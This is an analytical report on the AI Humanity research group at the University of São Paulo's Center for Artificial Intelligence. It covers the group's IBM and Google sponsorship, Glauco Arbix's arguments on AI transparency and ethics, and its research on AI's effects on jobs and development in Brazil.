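# AI, public policy and work in emerging countries: the research of Glauco Arbix's group at the University of São Paulo's Center for Artificial Intelligence

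## Who does this research, and who pays for it?

The Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) at the University of São Paulo (USP), in Brazil, opened in October 2020 with money from IBM, the university, and FAPESP, the state of São Paulo's public research funding agency. Most of its work is computer science, on problems such as language processing in Portuguese and ocean forecasting. The sociologist Glauco Arbix and the political scientist João Paulo Veiga lead its AI Humanity team, which studies the social and economic effects of AI.

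Arbix and his colleagues write about AI ethics, Brazil's AI policy, and jobs and development in countries that do not lead the production of AI. Much of their work consists of essays, reports and newspaper commentary. Essays depend more on their authors' judgement than experiments do, and experiments have measurements that other researchers can check by repeating them, so the researchers' careers and funders matter more here.

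### The centre and its money

C4AI grew out of a competition that FAPESP and IBM opened in March 2019. They invited research groups in the state of São Paulo to bid for a new AI centre, and each offered US$500,000 a year for up to ten years. They mainly wanted better algorithms, tools that work in Portuguese, and applications in industries such as oil, farming, finance and health. According to T&B Petroleum's *Fapesp and IBM select partners for research center on artificial intelligence* (2019), the centre could also study the socioeconomic implications of AI in those industries, so social science was welcome in a bid but optional.

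International experts chosen jointly by IBM and FAPESP helped assess the bids, and USP won. In a notice of the result, the software industry association ABES said the university would contribute up to US$1 million a year in buildings, laboratories and staff, bringing the possible total to US$20 million over ten years.

By the time the centre opened, the funders had restated their commitments in Brazilian reais and for a shorter period. Alisson (2020) reports in *Center for Artificial Intelligence supported by FAPESP, IBM and USP starts operating* that IBM and FAPESP would each give R$2 million a year for five years, and that USP would give R$4 million a year. USP's half pays for facilities, teachers, technicians and administrators, while the money from IBM and FAPESP pays for the research programme. IBM therefore provides a quarter of the R$8 million annual total but half of the research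 programme's funding. The published sums cover the whole centre and do not show how much reaches AI Humanity.

The centre is based at InovaUSP, a research and innovation building on the main campus in São Paulo, and has a second site in São Carlos. It works with three other institutions: the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), the aeronautics institute ITA, and the Ignatian educational foundation FEI. Its five initial subjects were health, the environment, food production chains, language processing for Brazilian Portuguese, and the future of work. Alisson reported that the centre would study public policy for AI alongside the future of work.

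FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)* now lists four research areas, and the future of work is no longer named among them. The closest replacement is a broader area, "assessments of the state of artificial intelligence and its impact on society".

The grant ran from August 2020 to July 2025, according to FAPESP. It is unclear whether it was renewed. The original call allowed for ten years, so a second term was possible, but FAPESP's entry for the centre mentions none. The centre seems to have continued. In August 2026, *AI at USP*, a web page by CIAAM, another AI centre at the university, still listed C4AI as a current project and named USP, FAPESP and IBM beside it. This is only weak evidence that the funding continued, since a web page can keep a sponsor's name long after the last payment.

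### The people

C4AI's undated member list, *AI Humanity*, has 16 names, including the two leaders. Arbix and the sociologist Alvaro Comin belong to USP's faculty of philosophy, letters and human sciences. Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira is at the university's law school in Ribeirão Preto, and Eugênio Bucci is at its school of communications and arts. Eduardo Zancul and Mario Sergio Salerno are at the engineering school. Dora Kaufman and Lucia Santaella teach at PUC-SP, and Carlos Torres Freire works at Cebrap, a social research institute in São Paulo. Few university groups that write about AI policy combine sociology, law, engineering and media studies, though the list does not show how much time each member gives to the team.

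Arbix has worked in government as well as academia. He is a full professor of sociology at USP, where he also took his doctorate, and he held postdoctoral posts at Berkeley, Columbia and MIT between 2008 and 2010. He was president of Ipea, the federal government's institute for applied economic research, from 2003 to 2006, and of Finep, the federal agency that finances innovation, from 2011 to 2015. When he writes that the Brazilian state should do more to build up technology, he knows from experience how government does this, but he is also recommending the kind of work he used to run, so readers may want to allow for possible bias.

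Arbix took on a second role at C4AI as impact coordinator. C4AI says its Impact team aims to foster the use of AI in companies and the growth of Brazilian AI suppliers. Arbix and Claudio Pinhanez, an IBM research manager and the centre's deputy director, jointly coordinate innovation and partnerships. Arbix has therefore led the study of AI's social effects while also helping to promote AI in business, working on the latter with an employee of IBM, which sponsors the centre. The two roles are compatible, but there is some tension between their aims.

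In November 2025 C4AI listed Arbix as on leave from the coordinator's post, with Veiga acting in his place. The centre gave no reason or return date, and it is unclear whether Arbix has since resumed the post. A few weeks later he was speaking publicly for a new university project.

### Public teaching on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within a few months the group was explaining it to audiences outside the field. C4AI's *Events History* lists a dialogue with Arbix on ChatGPT on March 18, 2023, and a contribution from him on April 21. The title of the April event roughly states his position, that the university has an obligation to study ChatGPT and show its defects and virtues. On March 27 Kaufman and Veiga took part in a FAPESP event on whether ChatGPT was a collaborator or a threat. Carlos Américo Pacheco, who would later hold the university's Google-backed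 chair, was on the same panel.

The largest of these events was a day-long online seminar on March 21 about what ChatGPT meant for the university. It was free, and anyone could watch without registering. Meckien (2023), in *Newsletter #307*, described it as the first in a series of debates that would produce proposals for the rector's office, which was to set rules for using such tools at USP. Specialists in computing, sociology, engineering, law and education took part, along with a representative of the federal education ministry.

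The university's leaders had already leaned towards allowing ChatGPT. Márcio de Castro Silva Filho, the head of graduate studies, told Valeri (2023), in *ChatGPT e o meio acadêmico*, that the solution for USP was to use it responsibly, not to block it. But he worried that students who relied on it for essays and theses would lose practice in writing and reflection.

C4AI's role in organising the seminar is unclear. An event notice, STEP's *ChatGPT* (2023), credits both C4AI and the university's Institute of Advanced Studies. But Valeri named the institute as organiser, with Cebrap and NIC.br, a Brazilian internet organisation, as its partners, and did not mention C4AI. The institute did have a link to AI Humanity, because its director at the time, Guilherme Ary Plonski, was a member.

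### The chair with Google

On December 2, 2025, USP and Google launched the Cátedra IA Responsável, or Responsible AI Chair, at the Institute of Advanced Studies. A chair at this institute is a programme of research, training and public debate around an invited holder. In *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática* ("A responsible AI will not emerge automatically"), published in the business newspaper *Valor Econômico* on the day of the launch, its founders Pacheco, Freire and Arbix (2025) wrote that the chair should help Brazil move towards a transparent and inclusive AI that reduces inequality, widens access to health care, improves education and strengthens democratic institutions. They promised work on ethical and social problems, exchanges of students and professionals, and a forum in which Google and the university would share experience of building safe systems. Alexandre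 Freire is a senior director of engineering at Google.

Pacheco, the holder of the Google chair, is an engineer and economist who has spent much of his career running science institutions. He was executive secretary of the federal science ministry, rector of ITA and, for nine years, chief executive of FAPESP, the agency that pays for C4AI. The man who introduced him at the launch leads C4AI's social research.

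In *De olho no futuro* ("Eye on the future"), his speech at the launch, Arbix (2025) explained why the university had approached Google. He argued that Brazil needs to learn, absorb and develop AI quickly, but said of his own side, "We are not in a position to design new algorithms." They could, however, find people who were. He rejected dazzlement at the technology, the neo-Luddite view that it will bring an apocalypse, and technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own logic overrides society's choices. He argued that the course of AI is still in dispute, and that a responsible AI extends human thought and action without replacing them. He said the chair would work on regulation, the labour market and the safety of AI systems.

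In a call for applications dated June 25, 2026, the institute offered a USP postdoctoral grant under the chair. Five people applied, and the selectors ranked three of them (IEA-USP, 2026).

### Can the group criticise its sponsors?

Companies that sell AI have a large stake in how governments regulate it, so researchers who write about AI policy with money from IBM or Google may be less free to criticise those firms. Even without censorship, a researcher who hopes to have a grant renewed can choose a safer subject or soften a conclusion, and nobody outside would notice. This concern applies more to AI Humanity than to C4AI's ocean modellers, whose forecasts pose little risk to IBM's business.

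At C4AI, public money offers some protection. FAPESP and the university carry three quarters of the cost, and FAPESP's programme includes periodic evaluation. According to ABES, when the funders chose USP, FAPESP's scientific director, Carlos Henrique de Brito Cruz, said the centre would be a real collaboration and not just research contracted by IBM, because IBM had first-rate researchers of its own in São Paulo. That assurance is about who does the research and doesn't settle who decides what to study or publish. In the same statement, he described USP's plan as "of interest to IBM".

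The centre's public events give some idea of how this has worked in practice. C4AI has taken on awkward subjects, with events on facial recognition in policing in October 2021 and algorithmic discrimination in May 2022. In October 2021 it also held a round table on the regulation of AI in Brazil, the subject where IBM's interest as a sponsor was most direct. The two listed speakers were the congressman Eduardo Bismarck and Fabio Rua of IBM.

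Arbix briefly addressed the problem in the launch speech. He said that Google is a different kind of institution from a university but had shown itself open to dialogue. Differences could well arise, he said, but he was encouraged by the willingness to overcome them through permanent dialogue and mutual respect. He also promised that the chair would confront the risks of AI, including bias, disinformation and harm to work and democracy, and propose regulation that balances public safety and innovation.

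This is a weak reply to the objection. Dialogue works only while both sides want it to, and the speech doesn't cover who would have the final say if Google disliked a finding. Overcoming differences is also a doubtful aim for researchers who study regulation, because their job will sometimes be to maintain a disagreement with the company and publish it.

Written terms would give more assurance than goodwill, for example by guaranteeing that researchers may publish without the company's approval and that the university alone appoints the holder and the fellows. USP and Google appear not to have disclosed how much Google is paying or any such terms, though the contract may contain them. The Institute of Advanced Studies announced an initial length of four years for another of its chairs, on educational assessment with the Ayrton Senna Institute, as Meckien reported in 2023, but the speech and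 the newspaper article that launched the Google chair give no length.

The article is also the first sample of the partnership's work. Pacheco and colleagues name racial and gender bias, privacy and disinformation as risks, and attribute them to training data, the design of algorithms, people's habits and outdated rules. They call for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision before general rules apply. They do not discuss the market power of the large AI companies, which many critics of Google would raise first. One short article written for a launch is weak evidence of Google's influence, and many people with no tie to the company also favour sandboxes. It will be fairer to judge the chair by whether its researchers study market power, and by how their conclusions compare with Arbix's earlier work, such as his 2020 article on transparency in AI. Outside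 scrutiny would also help, but *Valor Econômico*, which published the launch article, has a seat on the chair's council.

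## What does Arbix argue about ethics and transparency in AI?

Arbix (2020) argued that ethical rules for AI should bind people and institutions first, and algorithms only second. He made this argument in *A transparência no centro da construção de uma IA ética* (*Transparency at the Heart of Building an Ethical AI*), an essay for *Novos Estudos*, the journal of the research institute Cebrap. The essay relies on other people's research and contains no measurements of its own.

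Arbix republished almost the same text in 2021 as a chapter of *Inteligência Artificial*, edited by Cozman, Plonski and Neri, with a blunter title, "Algorithms are not intelligent and have no ethics, we do".

### From the technology to its makers

Arbix begins by treating AI as a set of general-purpose technologies, like steam power, electricity and digital computing before it. Following the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, he lists four traits of such technologies:

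- They find uses in practically every sector of the economy.
- They generate further innovations and improve performance wherever people apply them.
- They strengthen research and development.
- They increasingly serve as basic tools for new discoveries and inventions.

The last two overlap a good deal, and together they are why Arbix singles AI out. He thinks it could change how people invent things, and so affect growth and social life more than most technologies do.

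Arbix argues that technologies are social artefacts, made by people subject to political conflict, economic pressure, inequality and habit, so even a technology as powerful as AI does not determine the course of history by itself.

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. During training, the program processes examples and adjusts the strength of its connections until its outputs improve. To recognise a dog, it needs thousands of pictures, but no programmer writes down what a dog looks like. The network learns its rules for sorting new pictures during training, and even its designers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Older techniques such as decision trees, which put a case through a series of explicit tests, are much easier to trace.

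Arbix sees a dilemma in deep learning, because the complexity that makes it accurate also makes it opaque. This trade-off may be weaker than he suggests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that empirical studies have failed to find a clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. A simpler, more explainable model may therefore be about as accurate in some tasks.

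Arbix asks for explainability and auditability in response to opacity. Explainability means that people can trace how a system reached its result, from its design to its final use. Auditability means that users or public officials can review its decisions, test them and correct them. But he doesn't think engineering alone can provide either. Deep learning operates inside what he calls sociotechnical systems, made up of developers, manufacturers, users, public managers and the organisations they work for. He writes that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that we call a machine trustworthy only as a metaphor.

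Arbix argues that the makers of an AI system bear more responsibility as the system becomes more autonomous, whereas some researchers had suggested that they bear less. He argues that learning systems are ethically unpredictable, either because they cannot represent moral reasoning or because nobody has properly matched their values to those of the society around them. He adds that society expects the creators of these systems to answer for them before it will trust the technology.

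This is the weakest step in the essay. We usually hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, and the makers of a more autonomous system can foresee and control less of what it does. Arbix could reply that a company that releases a system it cannot predict has chosen to run that risk, much like a firm that sells a drug without proper trials. But he doesn't make this reply or say how to divide responsibility among the developer, the bank or hospital that buys the system, and the employee who relies on it.

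### Who counts as creditworthy?

Arbix's clearest example is lending. An app that grants or refuses loans needs a definition of creditworthiness, a concept he calls slippery. Programmers may combine it with the lender's expected profit, the risk the lender will accept, or the number of instalments that makes commercial sense. Arbix gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose five people each ask to borrow R$1,000 for a year. The lender knows each person's true chance of default, so the data contain no bias or error, and anyone who defaults repays nothing. The interest varies because some applicants have better offers elsewhere. One programmer defines a creditworthy applicant as someone whose chance of default is 5% or less. Another defines it as someone from whom the lender can expect to earn at least R$100. Expected profit is the interest multiplied by the chance of repayment,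 minus R$1,000 multiplied by the chance of default. For Carla, who would pay R$300 in interest and has a 10% chance of default, that is 0.90 × 300 − 0.10 × 1,000, or R$170.

| Applicant (invented) | Chance of default | Interest | Expected profit | Low-risk definition | Profit definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2% | R$60 | R$39 | Approve | Refuse |
| Bruno | 4% | R$150 | R$104 | Approve | Approve |
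| Carla | 10% | R$300 | R$170 | Refuse | Approve |
| Davi | 15% | R$400 | R$190 | Refuse | Approve |
| Elisa | 30% | R$400 | −R$20 | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the profit definition, the lender rejects Ana, the safest of the five borrowers, because she would pay too little interest. Both programs work as their designers intended. Someone had to choose between the definitions before training began, and Arbix wants the public to notice subjective choices like this one.

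Biased data make things worse, because data on age, income, gender and schooling can all carry existing prejudice into the result. Arbix quotes Barocas and colleagues to add that a model trained on an unrepresentative sample will tend to make systematic errors, and that the usual checks can miss them because the test data come from the same sample. Even a representative sample doesn't guarantee that a model works equally well for every group.

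The example shows that human choices matter, but it is less informative about deep learning. A clerk with a spreadsheet could apply either definition, and the bank could publish the one it chose. Applicants lack this information only because the bank withholds it, and a disclosure law could fix that. Such a law would not make a neural network understandable, because its owner doesn't have the explanation either. Arbix uses "transparency" for both problems, although they need different remedies.

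### Codes, company boards and the Toronto Declaration

By 2020 companies, governments and research bodies had written many AI ethics codes. Arbix saw an early consensus among them on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. He welcomed this but thought it insufficient. He argued that most codes have no means of enforcement and that they do not always identify the real problem. People who share a principle can also disagree about how to apply it. For example, two people who both believe in fairness could defend different lending rules from the table.

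He also worried that if the public ignores the issue, developers and researchers can settle the ethics of AI inside laboratories and corporations. Laws, by contrast, come with checks and balances and some democratic participation. He would keep ethics boards but give them more power. He thought companies and universities should have expert committees with the authority to monitor projects and even halt those that depart from their organisations' announced standards, and that people who work on AI, from developers to policymakers, should be trained and assessed in ethics. He also called for technical standards and an adequate regulatory framework.

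He also distrusts self-regulation because of market power. He described advanced AI as an oligopoly, in which a few companies in a few countries control enormous databases and directly influence the writing of regulations. He said authorities had tended to react only after the damage was done. The passage also appears in the 2021 chapter, and Cozman and colleagues acknowledge IBM's support at the front of that book. IBM's sponsorship therefore did not prevent the criticism from being published, although the passage doesn't mention IBM. The subject is absent from the 2025 launch article for the Google chair.

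For practical guidance he turned to the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, which Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now published in May 2018. It applies international human rights law to machine learning. Arbix thought that its guidelines could steer public policy towards four steps:

1. Create formal and informal forums, at national and state level, where government, business, universities and civil society design the governance of AI together.
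2. Record, document and debate examples of good ethical practice.
3. Advance the discussion of procedures and protocols for reducing ethical risks in the production of AI systems.
4. Encourage ethical training for new generations of AI researchers, at every level of public and private education.

These are much softer than the Toronto Declaration, the document they come from. It says governments should protect people through binding laws, check systems for discrimination before buying them, and tell the public where they use them. They should use systems that outsiders can audit, and give victims a remedy, which may include compensation and sanctions against those responsible. They should also make clear who is legally responsible for a system's decisions, a question Arbix's principle about autonomy leaves open. In high-risk settings, they should not use black-box systems if nobody can hold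 them to meaningful standards of accountability.

Arbix had complained that ethics codes lack enforcement, yet none of his own four steps is binding. He partly addresses this by calling for regulation elsewhere in the essay, but he doesn't say what the rules should require. The 2021 chapter omits both the Declaration and the four steps.

### Accurate but opaque

In the essay, Arbix asks whether machine learning's accuracy will make up for its lack of transparency. He leaves the question open and, in a footnote, refers readers to a defence of the black box for a fuller discussion.

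That is a serious defence. When mistakes do little harm, as with an unwanted advertisement, people have little need for the reasons. When a system gives the best results available, refusing to use it also does harm, for example to patients whose cancers a radiologist working alone would miss. Opaque results can also start new research. A network trained on images of the retina could tell men's eyes from women's, a difference nobody had thought to look for. And people constantly rely on experts who cannot fully explain their judgements.

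But the argument holds only if somebody can say what the best result is. In the lending example that is in dispute, and a more accurate model would not settle it.

Buijsman attributes a more careful version to Durán and Jongsma. It requires reliability in a broad sense, which includes how people specified, built, tested and maintained the system. A program meant to detect criminality from faces would fail this standard even if it scored well on a test, because experts do not regard the shape of a face as a reliable sign of crime.

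Arbix concedes that AI may make fewer mistakes than people in several fields, and he notes that many computer scientists see transparency research as a complement to neural networks rather than a replacement. He considers human supervision practically mandatory in sensitive areas such as health, but adds that even then the doubt is suffocating. This falls short of a reply because he never says how accurate a system would have to be to justify a given level of opacity.

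His remarks on sociotechnical systems partly supply a better answer, and Buijsman has since developed a similar point with evidence. If a person makes the final decision, the important measure is how well the person and the system do together. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time. People without its help were right 55.5% of the time, and people who saw its advice were right 53.9% of the time, largely because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI.

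Too much trust also causes problems. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates using an AI system. Those given a more accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those given a less accurate one. These experiments are evidence against the view that only accuracy matters. They don't show that explanations would have fixed the problem, which would need to be tested separately.

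### Explaining decisions instead of systems

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, criticizes the demand for explainable AI for a different reason. He argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would want to know why his daughter hit her brother but not why she suddenly started dancing, and he thinks it would be odd to demand that all children be explicable.

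A general rule that AI must be explicable would therefore needlessly block useful systems. Robbins describes one that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He thinks we should judge it on its accuracy, because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before. But the caller could be worse off if the operator had come to depend on the system and stopped listening so closely.

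The catch in Robbins's title concerns high-risk decisions. An explanation of a loan refusal helps only if somebody can check that the reasons were acceptable. But Robbins argues that if we already know which reasons are acceptable, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that lenders should not leave loan refusals to opaque AI.

This problem is less serious than it seems. A lender may know that income, debt and payment history are fair to consider without knowing how much weight to give each, and machine learning can estimate the weights. An explanation could also reveal a forbidden reason, such as race, even if nobody has a complete list of the permitted ones.

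Arbix cites Robbins only for the point that recognising a dog is a matter of statistics, not reasoning, and doesn't take up Robbins's main argument. Arbix's essay is partly consistent with that argument, since he is most concerned about algorithms with a high social impact and wants rules aimed at people. But he gives no way to tell which decisions require an explanation, while Robbins at least offers a test, which is whether the decision could cause harm.

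Philosophers are still divided. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues for a prima facie duty to make machine learning explicable, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. In this view, explanations give the people affected by a decision good grounds for trusting it and give decision-makers more autonomy. Cheon's position is closer to Arbix's than to Robbins's, but it allows for the exceptions Robbins wants.

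This matters more because, by Buijsman's account, researchers still mostly could not explain large models well as of early 2026. Engineers can inspect every calculation in a deep neural network, but there are too many for anyone to survey, and a single calculation seldom means anything on its own. People usually discover a system's mistakes through extensive testing or in use, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Buijsman judges that current explanations typically fall short of what the ethical arguments require. He is a philosopher assessing deep networks in general, and he does not measure how well the newest language models can be explained.

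He proposes changing the role of AI. An opaque system may support a decision as long as a person can explain that decision without referring to the system's output. A loan officer might use AI to gather documents or flag missing ones, and then decide for reasons he or she can state. This would give Arbix much of what he wanted from transparency even though the network stayed opaque, but banks would lose some of the speed and savings that attract them to automation.

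### Human-like AI, seen from 2026

Arbix divided AI into a narrow kind, which handles specific tasks within predefined limits, and a strong kind, which has human-like intelligence. He wrote in 2020 that humanity was "very distant" from the strong kind. That assessment of AI's abilities is now out of date. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, work for long stretches without supervision and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so it no longer fit the narrow category.

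He had also counted consciousness, emotion and motivation as part of strong AI. Success at mathematics or programming doesn't show whether a machine has these, so his judgement could still be right about inner experience even if it was wrong about ability.

Arbix's case for holding makers responsible never depended on the forecast, and it becomes more pressing as systems do more by themselves. The forecast did matter to his decision not to pursue the idea that machines more intelligent than people could threaten human existence. He mentioned the idea, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the engineer Ray Kurzweil, but set it aside as controversial and remote. Remoteness is a much weaker reason for doing so in 2026.

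## What does the group say about jobs and development in emerging countries?

In his work on development, Arbix asks how a country that does not lead the production of AI can still benefit from it. He discusses this in his introduction to Revista USP's *Dossiê inteligência artificial na pesquisa científica* (2024), a collection he organised on AI in scientific research. He writes that Brazil, like most countries, is short of computing infrastructure and semiconductors and has poor access to the databases behind large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. As in his 2020 essay, he objects that a few companies dominate the field, and he now considers them stronger than most countries.

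The essay argues this without giving figures on how much computing power Brazil has or needs. It also uses evidence loosely in places. Arbix lists several advances of 2023 that he thinks would hardly have been possible without AI. AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, fits that description. But his list also includes the diabetes drug Ozempic, which American regulators first approved in 2017, and he doesn't explain what AI contributed to it.

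### Large models and open ones

Arbix saw two competing trends. Some companies were building ever larger models, because more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had improved performance. This costs billions of dollars, which most countries would struggle to match. Other developers were trying to bring smaller, open-source systems close to the performance of the most advanced models. He didn't predict which approach would succeed, but Brazil would benefit more if the open systems did, since researchers can adapt an open model without first paying to train one.

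By late 2026 open-weight models had come close. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, though its maker may keep the training data and code private.

However, the leading open models don't come from small organizations. New models will also be open only if companies keep choosing to share them. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, has released many of its Qwen models but kept some of the largest closed. Brazilians can keep using a model they have downloaded, but they have no say in whether the next one will be open. They also need chips to run any of these models.

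### Public data and a national ecosystem

Arbix wants Brazil to build a national ecosystem for AI, with its own rules and institutions. It would train more AI professionals and make better use of the data held by public bodies such as SUS (the public health service), Inep (the federal agency for education statistics and exams) and IBGE (the national statistics office). He expects this to help with chronic underfunding and to form a community of researchers who work on the problems Brazilians feel most. Without it, he thinks Brazil will struggle to take part in writing global rules for AI.

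The public data are the most practical part of this plan, because Brazil has them and foreign companies mostly don't. A hospital could adapt an open model to Brazilian patient records for far less than it costs to train a large model from scratch. Sickle-cell disease, which Arbix mentions, affects more than 60,000 people in Brazil, most of them Black, and a tool trained on the records of other populations may work poorly for them. But the essay doesn't say who could use the data, how the state would protect patients' privacy, or what would stop foreign companies from profiting more from the data than Brazilian ones.

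In the 2021 chapter *Quais são os requerimentos e desafios para a inovação na era digital?*, Arbix put skilled people first among the requirements for innovation, because without them a country cannot even copy technology well, let alone develop it. He also wanted Brazilian firms to pursue foreign markets even when the domestic market sustains them, since competition abroad raises productivity. He rejected both import substitution, Brazil's older policy of protecting local producers, and the belief that free markets will produce innovation by themselves.

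The chapter blames much of Brazil's weak record on unstable institutions. Budgets fluctuate, agencies' functions overlap, and the law is uncertain. Firms respond by lowering their ambitions, abandoning long projects or settling for being users of technology that is not always the most advanced. Arbix concludes that companies are not solely responsible for the problem and that more money alone would not solve it.

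Arbix suggests adding agencies modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, which has about 200 public employees and organises companies and universities around goals set by the government. Brazilian agencies mostly work from the bottom up. Under his proposal, public bodies would choose large challenges, such as vaccines or smart farming, and invite researchers and companies to tackle them. He also praises Embrapii, which connects companies with research centres and dates from late 2013, when he was president of Finep.

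But such an agency would need steady funding and patience, which Arbix says Brazilian institutions seldom provide. He wants the new programmes to avoid this instability but doesn't explain how they would.

His figures show a large gap in automation. He cites the International Federation of Robotics, which reported a world average of 113 robots per 10,000 employees in 2019, with 918 in Singapore and little more than 10 in Brazil. He warns that such indicators aren't enough to determine how digital Brazil's economy is, and low wages may explain part of the gap, since a robot saves less money where workers cost less. The gap in research spending is smaller. World Bank figures that Thiago Meireles compiled for his doctoral thesis (2023) put Brazil's spending between 1% and a little over 1.25% of GDP from 2011 to 2017, above India's but well below Sweden's 3%.

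### Cheaper cognition

In his 2025 speech at the launch of the Google chair, Arbix argued that AI is the first technology to drastically cut the cost of cognition. Earlier machines replaced muscles, whereas AI enters areas that people until recently considered exclusively human.

Computers cut the cost of arithmetic and record-keeping long ago, so AI is not the first technology to make mental work less expensive. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024) explain in *Buffer or bottleneck?* that earlier digital technology took over routine tasks, which programmers could write down as rules. AI can also perform non-routine tasks that people learn mainly through practice, including some of the work of doctors, lawyers and software engineers.

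By making cognitive work cheaper, AI can either reduce or increase the demand for workers. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract, the firm may employ fewer lawyers, or it may cut its prices and attract clients who could not afford a contract before. Arbix believes society can influence the outcome. In a May 2023 interview, which Noujaim, Kipnis and Penz published in *Cadernos Vale a Pena Perguntar* (2023), he said it was a mistake to think that employers have only one technology to choose from. If employers have a choice, government can affect it, for example by buying systems that help nurses in public hospitals instead of systems that replace them. The speech proposes no particular measure of this kind.

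Assistance is harder to separate from replacement than this suggests. A tool that helps one clerk do the work of two may replace the other clerk. Gmyrek and his co-authors cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished their tasks in 56% less time, and a study in which customer support workers resolved more problems per hour, with novices gaining the most. The tools helped these workers, but the results don't show how many people their employers went on to hire.

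Members of AI Humanity also differ on how worried to be. Arbix told Noujaim and colleagues that technology takes time to affect the economy, that the industries of the twentieth century created more jobs than they destroyed, and that forecasts are risky this early in the cycle. Kaufman was more worried. She argued that workers displaced by earlier automation could move into growing services, but that automation is now spreading through every sector, so displaced workers have fewer places to go. She expects pay for the remaining human work to fall as more people compete for it. She noted that Brazilian banks employed 900,000 people in 1986 and about 300,000 in 2023. Most of that fall came before modern AI, though, and the end of very high inflation also reduced the banks' need for staff.

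Comin argues that rich countries with ageing populations are short of workers, so their companies develop labour-saving technology. That technology then reaches countries such as Brazil and India, where the problem is finding better work for the people already available. He also worries about Brazil's industrial workers, who are typically middle-aged or older men with at most a secondary education. Some of them end up driving for Uber, with less security, income and status. These men can be left worse off even if the country creates as many jobs as it loses.

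Comin was less reliable on numbers. He said that the World Economic Forum's survey of large companies projected a negative balance of about 24% between hiring and firing in 2023–2027. Gmyrek and his co-authors give the survey's global figure as 23% and describe it as churn, which counts both jobs created and jobs lost and so can be high even when the two are nearly equal.

### How researchers calculate exposure

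Estimates of AI's effect on work usually begin with occupational exposure, which measures how many of a job's tasks AI could perform or change. Researchers divide an occupation into tasks, score each task for what AI can do, and combine the scores.

| Task (invented) | Hours a week | Share AI could do | Exposed hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering routine emails | 12 | 90% | 10.8 |
| Updating spreadsheets | 10 | 80% | 8.0 |
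| Scheduling meetings | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |
| Receiving visitors | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Carrying documents | 4 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Total | 40 | | 23.8 |

The clerk's exposure is 23.8 divided by 40, or about 60%. This does not mean that 60% of clerks will lose their jobs, or that any one clerk has that chance of losing theirs, because the clerk might spend the freed hours on other work, and the employer might never buy the system.

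Meireles used a published measure by Tolan and colleagues that gives each occupation a score between 0 and 1. They linked 59 kinds of task to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure AI's progress.

### Does the group have its own estimate?

AI Humanity's work on jobs seems to be mostly argument. In *O futuro do trabalho* (2021), Brandão wrote about a future of work between automation and the integration of people with machines. According to his profile in the Brazilian research database BrCris (*Rodrigo Brandão de Andrade e Silva*), he also studies how technology strengthens some occupations, such as data annotation, the labelling of examples that AI systems learn from. Comin coordinates a C4AI research group on digital labour markets.

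Meireles's thesis comes closest to a forecast. Meireles is a researcher at Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that collects data on the use of information technology, and he summarised the thesis for the centre in *Is this time different?* (Meireles, 2024). He is not on C4AI's list of AI Humanity members, but Veiga supervised the thesis, Comin was one of its examiners, and Meireles thanked C4AI's humanities group for discussions he called essential to it.

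Meireles applied the exposure scores to government records of every formal job in Brazil from 2008 to 2019. He found the highest scores in skilled occupations with few workers. The occupations scoring above 0.99 were mainly in electrical engineering, electronics and telecommunications, and together employed about 33,000 people, or 0.07% of the formal workforce. The ten largest occupations in information technology also scored very high and employed about 572,000 people.

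Most Brazilians in formal work are in other occupations. The ten most common occupations employed 12.3 million people, more than a quarter of the formal workforce. Cleaners and shop assistants scored 0.2 or less, while lorry drivers and security guards scored between 0.2 and 0.4. Only office assistants and administrative assistants were in the highest band, but together these two occupations employed about 4.1 million people. The summary of the thesis describes the most threatened occupations as a small part of the labour market, which is true of the engineers but not of these office workers.

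Meireles then projected the figures to 2035. His preferred method, ARIMA, extends a series of numbers from its past pattern. It predicted that formal employment would return to about its 2014 peak and that pay inequality would rise. A second method, random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, gave no clear trend in employment and an implausible jump in inequality in the first year.

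These projections are weak evidence about AI. They project 16 years from only 12 yearly observations, which end before ChatGPT. The only outside variable is the exposure score, and Meireles had to project its future values too. That extrapolation has probably gone wrong, because his list of the most exposed occupations in 2035 includes general farm workers, even though the measure gives low scores to physical skills. The predicted recovery in employment may do little more than continue an old trend. Meireles acknowledges that he cannot establish a causal link, that his method leaves out occupations that do not yet exist, and that the task data come from Europe and the United States.

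### Why exposure is a poor forecast for Brazil

The government records leave out informal work, which is widespread in Brazil. An office assistant who loses a job and starts driving for an app drops out of these records but is still working, probably with less protection. A forecast of formal jobs therefore cannot show whether people who lose them find other work, or how good that work is.

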